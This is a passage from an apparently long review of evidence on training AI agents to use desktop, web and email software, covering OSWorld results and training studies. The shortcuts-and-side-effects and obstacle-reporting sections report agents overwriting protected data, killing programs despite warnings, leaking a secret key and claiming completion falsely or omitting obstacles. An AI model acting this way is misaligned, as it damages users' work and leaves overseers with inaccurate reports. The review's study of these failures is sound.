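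The training improved the model it started from. On GAIA, a test of questions that require searching and using tools, the score rose from 59.8% to 96.0%. On MLE-Bench-Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, the agent won medals in 43.9% of cases, up from 24.2%.

The comparison with Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, which the team groups as models of over a trillion parameters, is less impressive than the title suggests. Agents-A1 beat all three on 5 of 16 tests. Three of those five were science tests in which Agents-A1 could search and run code while the larger models worked without tools. The other two were a search test and a test of following detailed instructions. On MLE-Bench-Lite, where an agent may have to spend twelve hours improving its own work, the larger models won medals in 62% to 73% of cases. The team attributes the gap between them and Agents-A1 to the difficulty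 of keeping a stable goal, remembering past decisions and avoiding repeated experiments.

The size of the improvement from training can be uncertain. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, the starting model's official score was 81.2%, but the team measured 32.5% when it ran the test itself. The trained model, Agents-A1, scored 79.8%, which is either about 47 points higher or 1.4 points lower, depending on which starting score is right.

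None of the 16 tests involves operating a screen. The study supports the view that practice can replace model size for some work with search engines and tools, but it doesn't establish this for third-party software in general.

### Longer practice sequences

If agents lose track of their goals over long tasks, practising on longer tasks might help more than practising on more tasks. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) tested this with pull requests, or proposed sets of changes to a software project. It linked as many as five related requests in a chain, and the agent had to build each change on its own earlier work. The training data included only attempts that closely matched what the human programmers had done. The 239 examples averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls.

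Fine-tuning the open model GLM-4.6 on these examples raised its score from 15.7% to 23.1% on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with many different tools. Its average over six tests rose from 44.1% to 47.5%. GLM-4.6 had produced the examples itself, so it wasn't imitating a stronger model. These gains are some of the best evidence for reading 2, in which light fine-tuning draws out what a model can already do. But the fine-tuned model is still far from dependable, since it failed more than three-quarters of the Toolathlon tasks.

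More examples were not always better. Training on 2,786 single pull requests lowered GLM-4.6's average to 31.5%, and its score for fixing bugs in real software fell from 60.8% to 16.6%. In another comparison, extending the chains from about 59,000 to 85,000 tokens improved scores by up to 8% in relative terms. But the longer chains also completed work that the shorter ones had left unfinished, so the agent may have benefited from seeing completed tasks as well as from the extra length.

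Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, obtained larger gains from long recordings of command-line work. They collected 2,852 recordings from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaging 53 turns each, and fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on them. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model with 27 billion parameters rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. The models with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters gained 13 and 15 points, so the training helped the larger models about as much as the smallest.

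### Learning from recordings of people

In all of these experiments, someone had to build environments or collect demonstrations. The web already contains many videos of people using software, but they are hard to train on because a video shows a menu opening without recording where the person clicked.

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used recordings with logs of every click and keystroke to train a model to infer the missing actions from changes on the screen. They then applied it to 39,000 YouTube tutorials and obtained 1.52 million steps, each with a screenshot and an inferred action.

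The labeling model found only about 70% of the actions in a test set, and human reviewers accepted the details of only 66% of a sample. Even so, training on the videos helped. A general model with 7 billion parameters completed 4.5% of OSWorld tasks before any of this training. After training on human demonstrations alone, it completed 9.3% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. Training on half of the video data before the demonstrations raised this to 13.3%, and using all of the video data raised it to 15.8%.

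Training on videos also helped the model make use of extra steps. When the step limit rose from 20 to 50, the model trained only on demonstrations did not improve, while the model also trained on videos went from 14.1% to 15.8%. Lu and colleagues think the long video sequences taught it to persist and correct mistakes. However, GPT-5 had written a short explanation for every step, so some of the benefit may have come from GPT-5 rather than the people in the videos.

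This partly answers Patel's point about missing data, since records of software use exist and training on more of them produced a better agent. But a score of 15.8% was still low, and videos do not let a model try something different from the person on screen and see what happens.

The experiment is also hard to fit to the three readings, because the model learned from other people's records, as in pretraining, but the records were of the activity it would later perform. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar mixture for tool use. An early version trained on hard reasoning problems, without tool-use data, did substantially worse than a Qwen model on most agent tests after both received the same brief agentic training. Adding multi-step tool use to its pretraining data closed much of the gap. It also made later reinforcement learning more stable and raised the performance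 it reached. Pretraining can therefore prepare a model for practice, but the content of the data matters as well as the amount.

### When practice fails

Reinforcement learning has little to strengthen in a model that almost never succeeds. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) shows this effect by comparing models of different sizes. With one standard method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.1% and a 7-billion-parameter model reached 62.8%. Methods that explored more widely brought the smallest model up to 37.5%, but the standard method worked best at 7 billion parameters.

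*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a related failure. It trained models to predict how an environment would respond to their actions, then tested whether this improved their decisions in simulated customer service. Two stronger Qwen3 models improved substantially and came close to a much larger one, but the older Qwen2.5-7B had difficulty using what it had learned to make better decisions. The 239 pull-request chains also helped weaker models little, and the smallest Qwen3 model's average rose only from 16.4% to 16.8%.

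Reinforcement learning sometimes fails to help because the agent's own attempts give it nothing better to learn from. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that it added nothing to a small web agent that could already do its tasks. The method learns from attempts in which the agent picks its actions partly at random, and these were no better than attempts in which it always chose its most likely action. In a small pilot, expert demonstrations raised the untrained model's score by 30 points on tasks where reinforcement learning had added nothing.

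An agent can also earn more reward without learning the skill its developers wanted. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), agents had to ask questions before solving a problem. Their rewards rose during training, but their questions did not become more informative. The agents made poor use of the answers, so a good question rarely led to a better result, and training did little to reinforce good questions. An agent that runs errands for someone could easily have the same trouble, because it often needs to find out what the person wants.

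Whether a model benefits from practice seems to depend on whether it can already succeed occasionally and make sense of the result, not just on its size. A 2026 model with 9 billion parameters can benefit a great deal, as the next experiment shows, while a 2024 model of similar size may not.

### Software the agent has not seen

For third-party software, the most important question is whether practice carries over to programs the agent has never used. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having AI agents write 182 new desktop applications in 12 categories, including image editors, video players and spreadsheet programs. Versions within a category offered the same functions through different layouts, so a model could not succeed just by memorising button positions.

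They then fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters on recordings from these applications alone. The share of 244 OSWorld tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 41.4% to 57.0%. GPT-5.5 solved 71.3% on the same measure. Allowing three attempts is more lenient than the single attempt most users would want, but the improvement is large, and it can't come from familiarity with the test programs because the Qwen model's training included no OSWorld programs, tasks or recordings.

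If practice transfers best between programs that do similar jobs, the result fits the smaller gains Wang and colleagues found on unfamiliar websites. Someone who knows one spreadsheet program can soon use another, but that experience helps less with an unfamiliar online shop. The imitation applications also leave out many difficulties of real websites, including logins, slow connections, limits on repeated requests and rare server errors.

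Some skills seem to transfer more widely. After training on command-line recordings, Zou and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model completed 17.2% of tasks on AutomationBench, a test of business automation, up from 5.5%. Its partial score rose from 26.4% to 49.7%. Exploring, checking results and correcting mistakes are useful in both settings, which may explain the gain.

A new tool can also make an agent worse. When the Qwen Team gave Qwen-CUA a command line on MyPCBench, which tests agents on a simulated person's computer, the agent took fewer turns but its score fell from 58.7% to 55.1%. Qwen3.7's score also fell, from 51.6% to 41.8%. The team thinks the models had not learned when to switch between the command line and the screen. If so, a better harness may not improve an agent until the model has practised with it. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) reached a similar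 conclusion for agents with large sets of MCP tools. Organising tool calls better made these agents more efficient, but their task success improved substantially only after reinforcement learning.

The Qwen Team also tried Qwen-CUA on live websites through an internal Chrome extension, and reports that unfamiliar layouts, changing pages and recovery from failed actions exposed weaknesses that standard tests had missed. Researchers are still looking for cheaper ways to prepare an agent for each program. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) aims to replace some human demonstrations with material from a program's manual. The continued need for such work suggests that general practice does not yet transfer completely to new software.

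### What pretraining supplies and what practice supplies

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tests whether practice gives a model new abilities or only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If the original model already had an ability, it should eventually catch up with the trained one when given many attempts at each task. Models trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, under several training methods and on tasks that included command-line work. Still, no finite number of attempts can prove that the original model lacked an ability.

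Pretraining seems to supply the broad knowledge that lets a model understand a task, recognise what a program is for and succeed often enough to learn from its attempts. The 397-billion-parameter model's large advantage on unfamiliar websites is consistent with this, although its later training may also have been better. Practice teaches a model to act accurately, keep going after a failure and take fewer steps. It also teaches the conventions of particular kinds of software, which explains why practice helps more with some software than with other software.

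These experiments don't support reading 1, but none tests it directly, because the models had some later training or differed in more than their pretraining. Reading 2 has more support, since a few hundred good examples improved GLM-4.6 and a few thousand produced double-digit gains in command-line work. But screen-based agents kept improving as Wang and colleagues added thousands more tasks, and the best results came from Qwen-CUA's very large practice programme. This favours reading 3, provided the model is strong enough to learn from practice and the practice covers enough kinds of software.

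The experiments also separate size from practice less completely than the parameter counts suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the warm-up recordings for CUA-Gym, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied those for the command-line models. When a small agent learns from a larger model's successful work, some of the apparent benefit of practice comes from the larger model's pretraining.

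## Controlled tests on desktop and web software

Many of these training experiments measured progress on OSWorld or OSWorld 2.0, so how much they show depends on what those tests measure. In both, an agent uses real desktop software in a resettable environment, and a program then checks the final state. The tests differ mainly in how long and complex their tasks are.

### OSWorld's short tasks

The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released the OSWorld test in April 2024. The agent receives an instruction and a virtual computer running Linux, sometimes with a program already open. In one task, quoted in Epoch AI's review of the test, the agent must copy the last two slides of a presentation. In another, it must fill the background layer of an image with green, which takes six actions, the median for the test. About 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions. One of the longest, marking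 multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, needs 104. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes those by saying so.

The full *OSWorld* set has 369 tasks, but eight use Google Drive, and network problems can stop these from starting properly, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site. Most developers therefore test on the other 361.

In the original OSWorld study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to the abstract that LLM Stats reproduces. The models mostly had trouble finding things on the screen and knowing how the programs worked. The best model score matched the human score at the end of 2025. R&D World (2026) lists June 2026 scores on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, of 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

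The last of those figures is partly due to the harness. Anthropic had earlier reported 79.6% for Mythos Preview, then got 85.4% from the same model with a revised harness, according to Steel.dev, a site that compiles published scores.

The human baseline is also lower than one might expect for two-minute chores. The testers, who were college students, failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and the original study doesn't explain why. Epoch AI suspects that the slow attempts came from people learning unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. Flaws in the tasks probably caused some of the failures, so an agent that scores 85% is not necessarily better than a competent office worker.

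### What an OSWorld score measures

Epoch AI's first complaint is that the test keeps changing. In July 2025 XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed their structure. It has since altered about another 10% of the instructions. When a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores rise even if the agents haven't improved. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites, so their difficulty can change without anyone editing the test.

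A second complaint is that almost half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no use of a screen. An agent can do about 15% of them entirely from a command line. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with a short program, such as one that fills each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. Epoch AI found Claude Sonnet 4 downloading software packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness did not include a tool for running code. These methods are allowed because OSWorld checks only the result.

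Programming improved earlier than computer use, and a rising OSWorld score may partly reflect better programming. In the scaling dispute, that would make the score weaker evidence that agents can handle third-party software they can operate only through its screen.

Some tasks test how the agent interprets ambiguous instructions as much as its skill with software. In one, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides, and the two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear. About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the scoring program checks for an answer of 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Other checks are too lenient. An agent asked to zoom out of an oversized spreadsheet passes even if it shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10%. With this many errors, scores in the upper eighties are close to the highest the test can usefully measure.

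When XLANG Lab released the July 2025 revision, it credited the leading models' success mainly to extensive recordings of people using computers. This fits reading 3, in which practice has to grow along with pretraining, though the lab offered a brief assessment, not a controlled comparison.

### Longer workflows

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), released in June 2026, is the successor to the original OSWorld and has 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times longer than the median task in the original. About two-thirds require at least two programs or services. The rest require in-depth work in a single one, such as FreeCAD, which engineers use to design parts.

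The developers built and hosted 31 web services for the test, including email, banking, team chat and a visa application portal. Hosting them lets the developers start every run from the same state and use a program to inspect what the agent changed. It also removes the shifting layouts and anti-bot blocks of live sites, so agents probably do better in the test than they would on real third-party websites.

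Each task begins in a workspace that looks as if someone has been using it. Names, dates and amounts are consistent across the files, old messages and account records, which contain much of the information the agent needs but the instruction leaves out. A new email or chat message can arrive while the agent works. In some tasks the agent can also ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that answers only from a fixed set of facts.

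Each task has an average of about 27 checks on the final state. Most are ordinary programs, but a language model judges things like whether an email suits its context, and these judgements make up 11.5% of the total score. Two people worked through every task before the developers accepted it, and several agents attempted it so that the developers could look for loopholes. For example, a check that covered only the stops on a walking route would also accept a driving route.

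### A reimbursement claim

In one task, the user asks for help submitting a travel expense claim in an old-fashioned portal called ExpenseFlow. A guideline for the portal is already open on the screen, but the rest of what the agent needs is scattered.

| What the agent has to do | Where the information is | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the account codes and find out which documents to upload | The guideline | Following a tutorial |
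| Establish the correct amounts | Receipts and electronic tickets in Gmail, and card charges in an online bank | Combining sources |
| Fill in the employee's details | An earlier expense report | Inferring facts nobody stated |
| Revise the claim | A new email that arrives during the work | Noticing changes |
| Resolve an inconsistency in the evidence | Only the user knows the answer | Asking before submitting |

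A model that can read a receipt and fill in a form can do each step on its own. The task is hard because the steps depend on one another. If the new email changes what the user can claim, the agent has to revisit amounts it had already settled, and perhaps documents it had already attached.

Agents that attempted this task read the rules for account codes, compared the receipts with the bank charges and submitted a report, but the report could contain wrong fields or lack some supporting documents. Claude Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence across many screens but lost exact details of the daily allowance and the attachments before submitting. A report with such errors can get a decent partial score even though an accounts department would probably return it.

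### Results in June 2026

XLANG Lab allowed each agent 500 steps and set the models' reasoning to its highest level where possible. The first three agents in the table could issue several actions in one step.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
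| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

One can work out from the two columns how far the agents got on tasks they did not finish. A finished task contributes 100% to the partial score. If *B* is binary completion and *S* the partial score, the average score on unfinished tasks is

*U* = (*S* − *B*) / (1 − *B*).

For Claude Opus 4.8 this is (0.548 − 0.206) / 0.794, or about 43%. For GPT-5.5 it is 42%. The two agents made about equal progress on the tasks they failed, and Opus 4.8 was ahead because it finished more tasks. Letting GPT-5.5 take 500 steps instead of 150 made almost no difference, so it wasn't failing for lack of steps.

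Completion fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and every model plotted scored zero on the longest ones. That zero is weak evidence that the true completion rate is zero. If the longest group had fifteen tasks, an agent able to complete 10% of such tasks would still fail them all about one time in five.

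Factors other than length also made tasks difficult. XLANG Lab called a task easy for people if it took under half an hour, and easy for agents if their average partial score exceeded 70%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, meaning that the average partial score was below 30%. For example, people can easily close a pop-up that drifts across the screen. An agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is, and clicks where the button used to be, because in the simplified loop it looks only after it acts. XLANG Lab concludes that time horizons from software engineering transfer only partly to computer use.

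### Finding out which challenge caused a failure

The developers tagged every task with the challenges it contains, from a list of ten. A low score on tasks that contain a challenge doesn't prove that the challenge caused the failures. For example, an agent might give up on the expense claim because it can't find the employee's details. It would fail before it could overlook the new email, but a simple average would still lower its score for noticing changes.

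XLANG Lab therefore labelled each challenge in each recorded run of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 as handled, blocked or untested. A challenge was handled if the agent reached it and dealt with it, possibly by a sensible workaround, and blocked if the agent reached it and failed because of it. It was untested if the agent never reached it, failed for an unrelated reason or found a shortcut past it. In the example, the run counts as blocked for unstated facts and untested for mid-task changes.

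All of the agents were weak when they had to find or keep track of something the instruction did not spell out, including unstated facts, long lists of items, conflicting sources and circumstances that changed during the work. There is less evidence on changing circumstances, which appear in only ten tasks, than on unstated facts and long lists, which appear in 43 each, or conflicting sources, which appear in 39.

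A purchase-order task tests several of these weaknesses at once. While the agent is working on one request, a chat message cancels a rule it had been following, and another then changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to stick to their existing plan. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below. Claude Opus 4.7 left the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase.

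Agents also guessed or gave up when they should have asked the user. In one task, the user needs a student visa application form, but the evidence of funding is missing. The weaker runs submitted the form incomplete without asking for the evidence. On the six tasks that call for a question, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%. With so few tasks, that gap could easily be noise.

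Many of the other failures also involve a failure to verify. XLANG Lab classified what the agents were doing in each stretch of five steps. Locating things on the screen took 15.5% of the activity, working out how the tools behave 13.8%, and checking results 9.8%. Recovering from errors and repairing earlier work together took less than 7% for every model. These agents failed at least four tasks in five, so the small share is unlikely to mean that there was little to fix. Sometimes they noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

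The paper argues that progress depends less on larger models or longer budgets than on agents that keep an accurate picture of the task and correct their own mistakes. The data support its account of why agents fail better than its view of how to improve them. The seven models differ in both pretraining and later training, and the test does not rule out that a larger model would also keep a more accurate picture of the task.

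### Shortcuts and side effects

Of the two strongest agents in the failure analysis, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% on those and 37% on the screen. So even a test designed around graphical software measures both clicking and programming, as the original OSWorld did.

Some of this programming would be unwelcome outside a test. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface, and in about 14% the model extracted hidden data from inside an application. One agent dealt with an unexpected prompt by repeatedly killing the office program and ignoring its warnings about recovering documents. Owners of commercial websites may forbid or block such methods, so success that depends on them would not carry over to much third-party software.

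Some tasks also had checks for damage unrelated to the score. One agent uploaded a software project to a shared site with a secret access key in one of its files. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. In both cases the agent was making progress on the user's request, and a program that checked only the requested outcome would have missed the harm.

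### Scores since August 2026

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly, but the published figures come from different versions of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reported a partial score of 77.9% and a binary score of 41.7%. Later that month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial score of 72.6% for the model of that name. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores for several models on a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. Steel.dev adds results from Snorkel AI, which helped create the test.

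| Model | Version of the test | Partial score | Binary completion | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June release | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, Snorkel AI's run | 68.3% | 31.4% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, August release, offline tasks | 70.2% | | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August release, offline tasks | 72.6% | | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, August release, modified | 75.4% | 39.6% | Anthropic |
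| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August release, modified | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks | 79.5% | | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline tasks | 81.5% | | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, offline tasks | 83.5% | | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline tasks | 87.2% | | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks | 89.3% | | Anthropic |

Claude Opus 5 appears three times, with binary completion of 31.4% in one run and 39.6% in another. Anthropic had corrected some task setups and grading scripts, reported the faults to the test's developers, and warned that the results were not directly comparable with earlier ones. Fable 5.1's score rose by 5.6 points from the modified August tasks to the offline part of version 2.1, which contains only tasks that work without internet access. This difference is about as large as Fable 5.2's 5.8-point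 lead over Fable 5.1 on version 2.1.

The testers also judged and scored attempts differently. For tasks that needed a judge, XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic averaged five runs, while Google reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Steel.dev. Anthropic counted an attempt as zero when Fable 5.1's safety filters interrupted it, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to skill with software.

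The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because binary scores are low and close together, whereas Epoch AI charts binary completion. Simular's agent Sai has a higher partial score (73.0%) than Snorkel AI's figure for Claude Opus 5 (68.3%), but Sai completed fewer of the tasks (28.3% versus 31.4%).

The 89.3% for Fable 5.2 is compatible with very different completion rates. On the modified August tasks, Fable 5.1 averaged 62% on the tasks it did not finish. If Fable 5.2 averaged the same on its unfinished tasks, it completed about 72% of all tasks. If it averaged 80% on them, it completed only about 47%. The difference would matter a great deal to a user who wants the claim accepted.

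Comparisons within one version of a test are safer. Under identical conditions, Anthropic measured binary completion of 36.1% for Fable 5, 39.6% for Opus 5 and 41.7% for Fable 5.1. The improvement since June is real and seems too large to be explained by differences between test versions, but these figures don't show which kind of training produced it. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, together with "targeted training for professional environments". That description fits reading 3, but it also describes a release in which all of these changed at once.

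### Which weaknesses have shrunk

Inaccurate clicking was the main problem in the first OSWorld study but now seems minor for the leading models. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a given on-screen element, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. XLANG Lab had already concluded in June that agents were not failing because they lacked basic control over the screen.

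OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles three of the problems that made the June agents fail better than earlier models did. It asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. It takes in new requirements without dropping earlier ones, where older models sometimes treated a correction as a completely new goal. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can also keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session that no longer fit in the context window. The first two improvements presumably come from training. The notes are a feature of the harness, so part of the fix for forgetting is outside the model.

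Anthropic reports that, in its behavioural tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. OpenAI chose computer-use tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour and found unwanted outcomes in 2.4% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

All of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and none of it uses XLANG Lab's labels. A developer could apply those labels to new runs to see whether agents now handle an email that arrives mid-task or still fail before it arrives. Until someone does, the rise in overall scores is the best evidence that the weaknesses have shrunk, but it doesn't measure how much each one has.

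AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, helps to separate these weaknesses from trouble with using the screen. An agent works in a simulated company with 47 business applications, which it operates only through APIs. It must find the right commands, follow layers of written policy and ignore planted distractions, and it passes a task only if every check passes. Claude Fable 5 scored 17%, Fable 5.1 31.4% and Fable 5.2 51.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads Anthropic's comparison with 53.9%. Even without a screen to operate, the best agents still fail almost half of the tasks, although they fail far fewer than they did in the summer.

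### Whether long tasks are more than chains of short ones

A long task could be hard just because it gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, as in the earlier formula *p*ⁿ. Or it could require an extra ability, such as remembering at step 300 what the agent read at step 10. Comparing the two OSWorld tests seems a natural way to tell which is true.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed about 83.5% of the short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to *m* short ones in a row, the model should complete 0.835ᵐ of the long tasks. The value of *m* depends on how task length is measured. A short task takes an agent about 30 steps, and Opus 4.8 averaged 190 on the long tasks when it issued one action at a time, so *m* is about 6.3 by step count, which predicts 32% completion. Measured by human time, the long tasks are 48 times longer, which predicts 0.02%. Opus 4.8 actually completed 18.5% of the long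 tasks when issuing one action at a time.

The comparison can't settle the question, because long tasks are harder than a chain of short ones by the first measure and much easier by the second. The older test also contains faulty tasks, so the agent may not be responsible for some of the 16.5% of failures.

Repeated attempts are more informative, because random slips would seldom make an agent fail the same task every time. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of the 108 tasks in a revised version of Toolathlon, which tests agents on long tasks with many tools.

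| Result over three attempts | Expected if every attempt had an independent 77.8% chance | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 47% | 73.1% |
| At least one succeeds | 99% | 81.5% |

The agent always succeeded on about 79 tasks, never succeeded on about 20, and had mixed results on only about nine. Random slips could explain the nine. For the 20, the agent probably lacked some knowledge or habit that the task required, or the check was faulty, as Anthropic says a small number are. The runs averaged only about 24 turns, so the result may not hold for workflows ten times longer. The result is consistent with XLANG Lab's finding that failures cluster around particular challenges.

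To fix random slips, developers need to lower the error rate at every step, which more training of almost any kind might do. When an agent keeps failing the same tasks, it needs training in what those tasks require, such as using a type of software it has never practised on or checking for new messages.

### Obstacles that agents do not report

An agent that cannot finish a job can still be useful if it explains why. If an agent filing a claim reports that a receipt is missing, the user can supply it in a minute, when they might otherwise not find out until the claim is returned. Scores based only on the state of the software don't reflect whether the agent honestly reported the problem.

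OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, says that the company's two newest models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports related complaints from some early testers, who saw the models get stuck in unproductive loops and declare tasks complete too soon, despite impressive test scores. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that the experience could still be improved.

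OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. The models can evidently detect and describe an obstacle when instructed to, so the omissions are at least partly a matter of default behavior, which a larger model would not necessarily correct.

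## Email management: what it requires and how agents do

When an assistant handles email, failing to ask a question or report an obstacle can do harm, because the right response often depends on facts that the message doesn't contain. Suppose a customer called Dana writes to ask whether Thursday's call can move and whether the user could send the revised quote they talked about. The assistant has to recognise that the message needs an answer, find the thread about the quote, know which other times suit the user, and write a reply. It also has to decide whether to send the reply or show it to the user first, move the call in the calendar, and remember that the user said last month that no quote goes out before a partner approves it.

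Current models are not equally good at these seven jobs. The table gives a judgement for late 2026.

| Part of the work | In Dana's case | Can current models do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Mark the message as needing a reply | Yes, if the user's rules are clear |
| Finding earlier messages | Find the thread about the quote | Yes for single facts, less reliably for totals over many messages |
| Knowing commitments and preferences | Know that the user keeps Fridays free | They can work out a lot from records, but often lack the records |
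| Drafting | Write the reply | Yes, once they have the facts |
| Choosing whether to act or ask | Show the user the quote before sending it | Sometimes, and newer models do it more often |
| Acting in other programs | Move the call | Often for one program, much less often for several |
| Remembering standing instructions | Wait for the partner's approval | Usually, until the harness shortens the conversation and loses the instruction |

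### What was missing from four real emails

In 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI listed four kinds of email from the previous year and what would have stopped an AI from handling each. The last column is inferred from Ho's account.

| Email | What the AI lacked | Where it could get this |
|---|---|---|
| An approach about a possible job, with a chat about it | Whether Ho was interested, and when Ho was free | The calendar for the free times, Ho for the rest |
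| A follow-up to an earlier conversation about a project | What the two people had said | Notes or a recording, if either exists |
| A request for feedback on someone's work | Expertise in the topic | A more capable model |
| Advice for people interested in Epoch AI's kind of work | What the work is like for people, and how Epoch AI operates internally | Internal documents, in part |

Only the third email needed a more capable AI. For the other three, the AI lacked necessary facts, such as what two people had said over lunch, and a larger model would lack them too. Ho thought calendar access was easy to arrange, but that full automation might require regularly recording in-person conversations, which would create privacy and security problems.

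That last requirement seems too strong. A human assistant doesn't have recordings of every conversation, and asks when something is unclear. But questions take the user's time, and an assistant that has to ask about every message saves very little of it. Four emails from one researcher's inbox also can't show how common the problem is. Receipts, newsletters and delivery notices need much less background than a request for career advice.

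### Searching, sorting and drafting

The best evidence on search comes from ART-E, an agent that answers questions about a mailbox, such as "When does my colleague plan to move to Portland?" It can search for messages, open one and give an answer. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) explains how a small team trained it by reinforcement learning.

The team needed a large, realistic mailbox, so it used the roughly 500,000 messages made public through investigations of the energy company Enron. It gave a language model 20 messages at a time and had it write questions that those messages answered. The team then removed questions that no real user would ask, which left a few thousand with known answers. Another model could judge the agent's replies by comparing them with these answers.

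ART-E started from Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that answered about 40% of the validation questions correctly. Training raised this to 96%. OpenAI's o3, the best of the larger models that were only prompted, scored 90%. Training ART-E cost about $80 in computing and took about a week of an experienced engineer's time. A thousand searches cost $55 with o3, $8 with the smaller o4-mini, and roughly a tenth of the o4-mini price with ART-E.

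The agent also earned a small bonus for using fewer steps, and it was penalized much more for a wrong answer than for admitting that it couldn't find the right one. By the end of training, it took fewer steps than the prompted models and made up fewer answers.

These results fit reading 2 of the scaling claim, in which pretraining and light fine-tuning are enough. A general model with only a prompt answered nine questions in ten, and $80 of training counts as very light fine-tuning. However, the team trained and tested ART-E with the same tools and the same kind of mail. The test questions also had answers in a small batch of messages, whereas a real user may ask about something that was never in the mailbox.

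Agents did much worse on a broader set of email tasks. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 tasks in a simulated office account with 65 messages, 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. The agents used only API-style tools, so they didn't have to click on anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. A call that runs without an error can still fetch the wrong messages, and an agent can stop before it finishes the task.

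Claude Sonnet 4.5's results varied a great deal with the type of task.

| Type of task | Passed |
|---|---|
| Organising folders | 8 of 9 |
| Setting up filters | 8 of 10 |
| Writing and changing messages | 11 of 15 |
| Reading messages | 14 of 39 |
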